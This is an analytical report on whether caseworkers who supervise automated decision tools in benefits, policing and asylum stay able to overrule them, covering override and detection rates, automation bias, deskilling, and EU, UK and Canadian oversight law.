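# Whether caseworkers who supervise automated systems stay able to overrule them

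## What it takes to overrule an automated recommendation

Public agencies use software to help decide people's cases. For example, it can help officials determine which benefit claims to investigate, whether an arrested person is likely to reoffend, or what an asylum applicant said in a long interview. An official usually still makes the decision and may overrule the software, which regulators call human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, treats human oversight as an important control in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), but warns against expecting it to remove every risk.

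Human review works as a control only if the caseworker can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, and keeps that ability through years in which the software does much of the work. In this report, a caseworker is any official who decides individual cases, including police and immigration officers who do so. A recommendation is any output that points towards a decision. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether right or wrong.

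### One flagged claim

In an invented case, Mr Tobin receives a monthly housing benefit. He declared no earnings for March, but a payroll file shows that an employer paid him £1,900 that month. Overnight, software compares payroll files with declarations, scores each claim from 0 to 100 and marks those above 80 as "high risk". Mr Tobin's claim scores 86. The next morning it is eleventh of forty on a caseworker's list, with a suggestion to suspend payment.

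The flag is wrong because the £1,900 was back pay for a job he left in January, before his claim began, and under this benefit's rules (also invented), money counts in the month a person earned it. A letter from the employer explains this, but it is in the file as a scanned image, which the software does not process. The caseworker has a button to confirm and a button to override, and the override button opens a box for reasons.

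Her screen shows several kinds of recommendation. The 86 is a risk score. "High risk" is a category, which doesn't show the difference between an 81 and a 99. Categories are common. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a tool at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. A claim's place on the list is also a recommendation, though only about what to look at first, and the worst errors are claims ranked so low that nobody gets round to opening them.

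Some benefits agencies verify identity with face-matching software, which assesses whether two photographs show the same person. Many such systems work less well for people with darker skin, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight in US benefits programmes.

Unlike other automated recommendations, drafted text may have no override button. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, date the tool's rollout to April 2026 and point out that it writes new text, so it can omit facts that bear on the claim. To override a summary, a caseworker has to notice that something is missing. In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's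 page *Asylum*. That figure is some evidence of how often the tool erred, but it doesn't measure how often caseworkers would have noticed, because they never saw those summaries.

### Information, skill, time and authority

To override the flag on Mr Tobin's claim, the caseworker first needs information that the software lacks, which in this case is the letter. Without it, she has the same payroll entry as the software and no grounds for disagreeing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give this as a main reason for involving people, because people can bring in context that a system cannot obtain or process, and software is poor at judging matters such as whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive. Colleagues also supply such context, but Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that a precise-looking score or a convincing paragraph may discourage staff from asking one another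 for advice. She presents this as a likely effect, not a measured one.

She also needs the skill to judge the case. With the letter open, she has to know which month the money counts in and whether the dates and the sum fit the rest of the file. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medicine, saying that a physician with expertise in a disease is better able to tell when a system has misdiagnosed it.

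Caseworkers also need enough time to overrule a recommendation. A caseworker who handles forty claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about eleven minutes for each, which is enough to confirm a flag but probably not enough to find a scanned letter and ring a former employer. The time needed depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS notes that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the driving breaks a rule.

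The asylum summaries show how hard it can be to tell which work the saved time comes from. EIN, an immigration-law news site, reports that they saved an average of 23 minutes per case by streamlining the review of transcripts. Yet in an answer on a second Parallel Parliament page, *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris stated that decision-makers must read all the evidence in the claim. Both could be true if a summary mainly helps people navigate a transcript. But if caseworkers spend less time reading, they might miss an omission they would otherwise have caught.

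Finally, the caseworker needs the authority to overrule a recommendation in practice as well as on paper. Confirming one takes a single click, but overriding it requires a written reason. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may wrongly let a recommendation stand if they doubt they could explain their decision. The EDPS also cites fear of the consequences if an overridden recommendation later proves right. It reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides that the system formally allowed.

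Sterz and colleagues group the conditions differently, into causal power (the person can change something that matters), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority falls under causal power. Information and skill both contribute to epistemic access, and time pressure can weaken either. Their list also adds motive. A caseworker with the necessary information, skill and time, and a supportive manager, will still confirm the flag if she doesn't care whether it is right.

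Suppose the caseworker confirms a wrong flag because one of the four is missing: the letter never reached the file, she misread the rule, she had only three minutes, or her manager queries every override. In each case the agency's log will contain the same entry, "high risk, confirmed, payment suspended", that it would contain if the flag had been right.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six state and county systems, uses the recorded rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to assess whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers approve recommendations without scrutiny or that the software is good, so the measure can raise a suspicion but not settle it. A formal statement of the caseworker's role is even weaker evidence. The public register entry for Avola, a benefits tool, stresses that caseworkers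 have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "shaky reassurance" because staff may feel bound to accept an output that looks neutral.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

Splitting the recommendations by whether they were right shows what is missing from the log. The figures below, for a thousand recommendations, are invented.

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker overrides | Total |
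|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The override rate is the share of all recommendations that caseworkers override: 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they override: 30 in 100, or 30%. The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that they override: 30 in 900, or about 3.3%. The 30 overrides in the bottom row are corrective overrides. (Where a caseworker has more than two options, even a corrective override can swap one wrong answer for another.)

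Detection and false overrides have to go together. A caseworker who overrode everything would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless.

The override rate mixes both with a third quantity, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Call that share $e$, the detection rate $D$ and the false override rate $F$:

$$\text{override rate} = eD + (1-e)F$$

A second office with the same software could also make 60 overrides, of which 6 are corrective and 54 false. Its override rate would still be 6%, but its detection rate and false override rate would also both be 6%, so its caseworkers would do as well by choosing 60 claims at random. If an update halved the software's errors in the first office, to 50 in 1,000, the override rate there would drop to about 4.7% even though the caseworkers were as good as before. A falling override rate over several years could therefore mean better software,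 weaker caseworkers or some of each.

The EDPS checklist suggests "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as indicators of how well oversight is working. An agency can calculate override frequency from its log, but it needs to know which recommendations were wrong to calculate the error detection rate.

### Three ways for the same caseworker to miss the error

If the caseworker confirms the flag on Mr Tobin's claim, her judgement may have failed in any of three ways, which people often confuse.

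Automation bias means giving a recommendation more weight than the evidence for it warrants. For example, a caseworker reads and understands a letter that supports paying a claim, but suspends the payment because she assumes there must be a good reason for the system's flag. She would have paid if the same file had no flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition from earlier work. The definition distinguishes commission errors (following wrong advice, as here) from omission errors (missing a problem because the system raised no alarm). The caseworker would make an omission error if she approved a bad claim because the system hadn't flagged it.

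Complacency means checking a system's output too little because it is usually right. Suppose a caseworker never opens a letter in the file because the last two hundred flags were sound and thirty-nine other claims are waiting. If asked to go through the file properly, she would find the system's error at once. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some norm requires, and failures follow. The norm is hard to set because it is sensible to spend attention elsewhere when flags are nearly always right, so somebody has to say how much checking would have been enough.

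Deskilling means losing the ability to decide a case without the system, or never acquiring it. A deskilled caseworker can read a letter carefully and still be unable to work out which month the money belongs to, even if the system's flag is removed and she has more time. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. The wider sense is more useful for an agency, since a caseworker who joined after the software arrived may never have had the skill. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found junior staff who feared they could not do parts of the job without AI. These are reported fears, not test results, but they describe people who never acquired the skill.

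A different check detects each of these three problems. Automation bias appears when the same file gets a different decision with the flag than without it. Complacency appears in which documents the caseworker opened and for how long. Deskilling appears in the decisions she makes before seeing a recommendation or without one. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses because scores fall on assessments that the person used to pass, but this holds only where someone keeps setting the assessments.

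*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that each occurs in experts as well as beginners. Real caseworkers will therefore not fall into neat categories.

### When nobody learns the right answer

A second caseworker could reopen Mr Tobin's file and settle from the record whether he was entitled to his benefit in March, although in practice that may only happen if he appeals. Many other recommendations are forecasts, which a caseworker cannot settle by rereading the file.

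Bail is the standard example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this problem, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes can be observed. It also arises in child protection, where *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for the reports that staff chose to investigate.

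How much the missing outcomes obscure the detection rate depends on whether the system recommends detention or release. Suppose the thousand recommendations in the table are advice to detain. Each of the 60 overrides is then a release, and the court finds out who came back. The 940 acceptances are detentions, so nobody can separate the 870 correct recommendations from the 70 wrong ones. The detection rate could be anywhere from 30 in 970, or about 3%, if every accepted recommendation was wrong, to 100% if every one was right. If the recommendations are instead advice to release, the court learns the outcomes of the acceptances, and only those of the 60 overrides are unknown. The detection rate must then lie between zero and 46%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than the first.

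D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same asymmetry while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending (making very small loans). He could check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had made those loans and he could see whether borrowers repaid them, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans were never made.

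The gap also affects the software. A model trained on such records estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of the outcome for people with characteristics $X$ whom an official had already selected, but the agency wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance for anyone with those characteristics. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this mismatch.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) analyse a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment. Randomisation makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, including in how many would behave well if released. So if the judge releases two more of these well-behaved defendants per hundred in one group, she must be detaining two fewer of them there, and the researchers can compare the errors in the two groups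 without seeing every outcome. They found that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. However, the method compares groups, so it can't show whether a particular override was right. As D'Amour points out, nobody can rerun a decision to see what the same judge would have done without the score.

Without a trial, the obvious way to estimate each missing outcome is from similar cases that were decided the other way. This works if the records hold everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that missing outcomes become a worse problem when a judge sees information the algorithm doesn't receive. But an override first needs such information. If a judge releases a high-scoring defendant after hearing from his employer, it is because he seems unlike others with his score,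 so their outcomes are a poor guide to his.

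## What laws require of human supervisors

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, describes in some detail what a person who supervises an automated system must be able to do. As of December 2026, that part does not yet apply. The current rules come mostly from data protection law and depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision, which is an easier test to pass than whether the human did it well.

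### The supervisor in the AI Act

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A benefits agency that buys a risk-scoring tool is a deployer. The Act's supervision rules cover only "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many tools used in benefits, policing, asylum and border control.

Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These abilities all concern the system. A caseworker who had them would know that the software behind Mr Tobin's flag cannot read scanned letters, and she would have a working override button, but she might still not know which month to count back pay in.

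Any requirement that supervisors know the benefit rules comes from Article 26, which binds the agency. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article explicitly covers skill and authority but not time, though time presumably counts as support. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

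Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, but they do not have to monitor how well its supervisor performs. They must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept logs for only six months could not compare a caseworker's overrides in her third year with those in her first.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The officials most likely to use such systems may therefore be allowed to act on a match without the second confirmation.

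The EU AI Act requires providers to keep supervisors aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and they doubt that awareness is enough. Psychologists trace automation bias partly to the system's design and partly to the individual's motivation and the organisation around them. The provider controls the design, but the agency controls much of the rest and has no awareness duty. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a supervisor deferred too much requires establishing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is impossible for many decisions.

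They also quote a European Parliament opinion warning that relying on a human in the loop can make people "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". This comes close to describing deskilling, although Parliament was referring at least partly to skill with AI systems. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but neither it nor Article 26 mentions loss of skill.

### What the EU has postponed

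These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most of the public-sector tools discussed here, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates.

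Systems already in use are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed a tool in 2025 and never redesigned it could run it for five years before Article 26 applied. By then, some of the caseworkers supervising it would never have done the job without it.

One duty about staff ability, Article 4, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". The July amendment weakened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators justified the change mainly by the burden on smaller firms, but it covers government departments too.

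### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises. A separate directive places similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement.

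Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having somebody click "confirm". Regulators anticipated this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) likewise advised that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

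In December 2023 the EU's highest court (the CJEU) ruled on a related problem, in which one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimated how likely people were to meet their payment commitments, and banks used the estimates when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

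Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, explains that the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their right to information about the logic behind the score. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows adds that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

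The reasoning could extend to a fraud score that one public body calculates and another almost always follows, regardless of who signs the decision letter. But it depends on how often people accept a recommendation, and the judges did not need to consider whether those people were right to accept it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 through a second omnibus, separate from the one on AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first draft compromise among member states left out the change. Member states were still negotiating in late May 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's revised compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The proposal changes no one's duties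 unless the EU adopts it.

### The UK and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK version on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The articles contain little else about what makes involvement meaningful, although ministers can settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case.

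An agency that fails the test now faces lighter consequences. It may generally let software alone make a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. That rule probably covers most asylum claims and many disability benefits. The articles set no qualifications for the person who intervenes.

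Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets stricter requirements for decisions with greater impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points", and a human must make the final decision. Software may make lower-impact decisions alone. This rule is clearer than the British one because anyone can check whether a human made the final decision. But a department could comply by having a caseworker confirm everything the software recommends.

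### When courts have looked at the review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued one of the clearest rulings on token review, in a case about Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that their part had been much more than symbolic, and it applied Article 22. A public agency in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers had looked at and considered, which a log of confirmations doesn't provide.

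American courts have been more willing to trust human discretion. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) and *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), two state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judges remained free to disregard them. The Wisconsin court also required scores from COMPAS, the tool used in Loomis's case, to come with a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

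Green argues that the Wisconsin court contradicted itself, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any. This is a fair criticism of the court's reason for upholding the sentence. It is weaker against the general idea that a score may inform a decision without determining it, since a score could change the outcome of a close case and be outweighed in others.

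Green notes that both the EU authorities and the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. Frequent agreement is a rough sign of token review, but using it to measure quality is risky because an agency worried about Article 22 could raise its override rate without catching any more errors. A complaint to the ICO about Home Office immigration tools also raises the question of what counts as real review.

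### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's paper is the best-known argument that these laws are based on a mistake. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their central principle.

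Of the documents surveyed, twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, including the Canadian directive and the two American rulings. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. These include a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The survey therefore predates the final text of the Act's Articles 14 and 26.

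Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't cover most of the controversial systems, because a human already signs off on their output. Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly, and he cites experiments in which people followed poor advice and rejected good advice. The "meaningful" policies generally call for reviewers who can disagree, understand the algorithm, and weigh all the relevant information. But Green says that people often override in harmful ways, that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

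Green's second argument is that officials who believe a human will catch the errors will approve tools they would otherwise reject. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who had little say over the tool's design or the decision to buy it. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

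He would therefore make agencies justify each tool before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, an agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software could make it largely on its own. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

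Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to support any plan for human oversight with experiments, first on laypeople and then on practitioners. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of the models for this proposal is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

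### Whether better design could rescue supervision

Green calls this an open empirical question. He expects some improvement from better design, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. His evidence therefore supports the claim that supervision is unreliable, but not that it is useless everywhere.

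Green doubts that design can fix the problem because of a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Agencies adopt software because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to check it, and judging a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is convincing when the caseworker and the software have the same information, but less so when the caseworker knows something the software doesn't. The caseworker with Mr Tobin's file could be less accurate than the software across a thousand claims and still be right about his, because she can read the letter. Green would answer that the agency should then change the software to take account of letters, or stop using it. That seems right when the agency knows what the software misses, but caseworkers are also there to catch omissions that nobody has noticed yet.

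Some of his evidence on overrides is also questionable. He cites American judges who often overrode advice to release defendants, and he counts the higher detention rates as harm. The rates show that judges were harsher than the tool, but they don't show which overrides were wrong, because no one can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. His evidence that some judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score is stronger.

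Other authors are more confident that specifying the supervisor's job properly can help. Sterz and colleagues, whose conditions for effective oversight appeared in the previous section, think an organisation can diagnose failed oversight and often repair it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than only require awareness of it. Article 26 of the Act also partly addresses Green's complaint about blame, because it makes the agency responsible for choosing and supporting competent supervisors.

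None of this answers his objection to tools that would be unjust even if they were accurate. If police facial recognition is wrong in principle, competent supervisors only make it easier to defend. Evidence about caseworkers' skill won't settle that disagreement about which tools governments should use.

Green's alternative has its own weakness in long deployments. Practitioners who take part in an experiment before adoption will usually have learned the work without the tool. If they supervise it well, that is only weak evidence that they will still do so five years later, and even weaker evidence that recruits who never worked without it will. Green does call for continued monitoring, but his main concrete example is tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether caseworkers were losing skill.

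### Whether anyone has to test the supervisor

None of the European, British or Canadian rules described here requires an agency to test whether its caseworkers can detect wrong recommendations, either at the start or after the first year. Green similarly found no policy in his survey that required agencies to evaluate, before deployment, how people and algorithms work together.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Nearest requirement to a competence test |
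|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from 2 December 2027; existing public-sector systems have until 2 August 2030 | Supervisors must have the "necessary competence" |
| AI Act, Article 4 | In force, weakened in July 2026 | Support for AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | None in the article; guidance expects competent reviewers |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Involvement must be "meaningful" |
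| Canada's directive | In force | Recurring training for the highest-impact systems (2021 version) |

The Canadian directive comes closest to requiring that supervisors stay able to overrule a system. For systems with a very high impact, its 2021 version required recurring training courses and a means of verifying that staff had completed them. Washington State's facial recognition law similarly requires periodic training for the people who operate such systems. But completing a course is poor evidence that someone can spot a false match, and courses about a system's limitations won't necessarily maintain the skill of deciding a case without the system.

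A lawyer could argue that an agency breaches Article 26 if its caseworkers lose the "necessary competence" after they are appointed. That reading seems natural, since the article doesn't limit the duty to the day of appointment. But it sets no level of competence and no interval for checking it, and a regulator who suspected a breach would need test results that the agency has no explicit duty to collect.

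## Why supervising may wear down the skill it needs

Psychologists and engineers have given several reasons to expect supervisors to lose competence when a machine does most of the work, so a duty to appoint competent supervisors may not be enough. Most of these reasons come from process plants, cockpits and screening rooms, and some apply to benefits offices better than others. Each would show up differently in an agency's data, so an agency could in principle find out which ones apply to its staff.

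### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument is about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs need skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves. After a few years of watching, an experienced operator may have lost those skills. Taking over also needs more skill than usual because it happens when conditions are abnormal.

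Green's point about asking people to check software that outperforms them comes from the same paper. Bainbridge added that a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In casework, how much this matters depends on the recommendation. Nobody in a benefits office could recompute Mr Tobin's score of 86, but a caseworker who knows the rules can work out which month his back pay counts in without the software. She has no rules for working out a forecast, such as whether a defendant will return to court, so Bainbridge's objection is much harder to answer there.

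Other parts of the argument fit casework badly. Plant operators need time to build up a running picture of what the process is doing, whereas a benefits file doesn't change while someone reads it. Bainbridge also cites studies in which people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source where little happens, but a caseworker has to act on every claim. Still, Bainbridge warned that making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and caseworkers can click "confirm" in the same way.

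*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

### Where attention goes

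According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. For a caseworker with forty claims, checking one flag takes time from her other work. Since most flags are right, she rarely finds an error, and she checks less.

The habit can then reinforce itself. In the invented figures used earlier, the software was wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations and caseworkers overrode 60. A caseworker who never hears about the errors she missed would put the software's error rate at 6%, when it is 10%. If her checking slips, so that she catches only 10 errors and wrongly overrides 9 good recommendations, she will think the software is wrong less than 2% of the time, which will seem a good reason to check even less.

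Boredom may add to this. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that overseeing a system for long periods can become monotonous and detached from the work people trained for. They gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A short workshop can't show what happens over years, but a busy office might also allow only about 15 seconds per check.

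Caseworkers can become complacent without losing skill, so complacency should make them catch a smaller share of the system's errors over time without making their decisions worse on files that come without a recommendation. Their detection rate should also recover quickly after a publicised failure.

### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when researchers cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%. Later studies found the effect with baggage scans and mammograms. For caseworkers, wrong recommendations are also rare targets, and they become rarer as the software improves.

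To find out what changes in the searcher, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, $d'$) from how much evidence they want before reporting one (the criterion, $c$). For a caseworker with detection rate $D$ and false override rate $F$:

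$$d' = z(D) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(D) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity, meaning that people could still tell the difference but wanted more evidence before saying so.

The first office in the earlier example had a detection rate of 30% and a false override rate of 3.3%, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.3. If its caseworkers kept that sensitivity but became more cautious about overriding, detection could fall to 20% while false overrides fell to 1.6%. If they lost skill instead, detection could fall to 20% while false overrides stayed at 3.3% or rose. An agency that measured only detection could not tell whether its caseworkers had become more cautious or less skilled.

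Among the pooled studies, smaller ones reported bigger shifts, which suggests publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, so training and experience may not offer much protection.

The main complication for casework is feedback, because the criterion shifted further when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) ran the same letter-search task with and without feedback, with targets in either 80% or 20% of trials. With feedback, people missed a larger share of the targets when they were rarer. Without it, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms rose, perhaps because people suspected they were missing targets. Caruso and colleagues also cite a study of matching unfamiliar faces, the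 closest of these tasks to an identity check, in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

Many caseworkers never learn how their decisions turned out, so when the system rarely errs, they might wrongly override it more often rather than correct it less often. Telling staff promptly whether each decision was right should help them learn, but it may also teach them that errors are rare and make them slower to override the system.

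### Skills without practice

Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge thought knowledge did too, like a subject someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review, pooled 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without use, people lost half of their initial gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. These figures may not apply to reading a benefits file, which is a different kind of skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite earlier research in which cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. Tests of pilots and doctors who work with automation are also consistent with some loss of skill.

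Caseworkers rarely stop deciding altogether, so the question is what happens when practice shrinks. Gan and Gan use a simple rule:

$$y_{t+1} = q\,y_t + u_t$$

Skill next month, $y_{t+1}$, is the share $q$ of this month's skill that survives, plus $u_t$, the skill added by practice and training. Suppose 90% survives each month, which roughly matches the loss of half in six and a half months. A caseworker must then add 10 points a month to keep her skill at 100. If the software cuts that to 2, her skill falls to about 43 after one year and 26 after two, then settles near 20. The practice figures are invented, but they illustrate how most of the loss can come early. An agency that began testing in the third year would then find low, stable scores and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

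Whether supervising erodes caseworkers' skill depends largely on whether reading a file and agreeing with a flag counts as practice. Bainbridge doubted that it does, because an operator who follows advice gets no practice in working out what to do. She also held that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Many caseworkers got little such feedback before the software arrived, so some of the skills agencies fear losing may never have been very strong.

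New staff may never learn the skill in the first place. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Experienced caseworkers learned by deciding hundreds of ordinary claims. A recruit who always sees the score first may learn to judge whether a flag looks plausible without learning to decide a claim.

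Staff turnover would erode the skill more slowly than decay. If 15% of caseworkers leave each year and recruits replace them, 15% of the office will never have worked without the software after one year, and about 56% after five. This loss can be tested by comparing the unaided decisions of recruits who joined before and after the software was introduced, at the same length of service.

A caseworker who has lost the skill, or never had it, may be right to defer to the software. If the software is right 90% of the time, she would be right 70% of the time without it, and she cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, her best policy is to accept all its decisions, but then she will catch none of its errors.

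### Blame and workload

Caseworkers also have reasons unrelated to ability for accepting recommendations. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag can blame the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. The EDPS and Sterz and colleagues both mention this fear of blame, and a Swiss study of caseworkers' reputations is also relevant.

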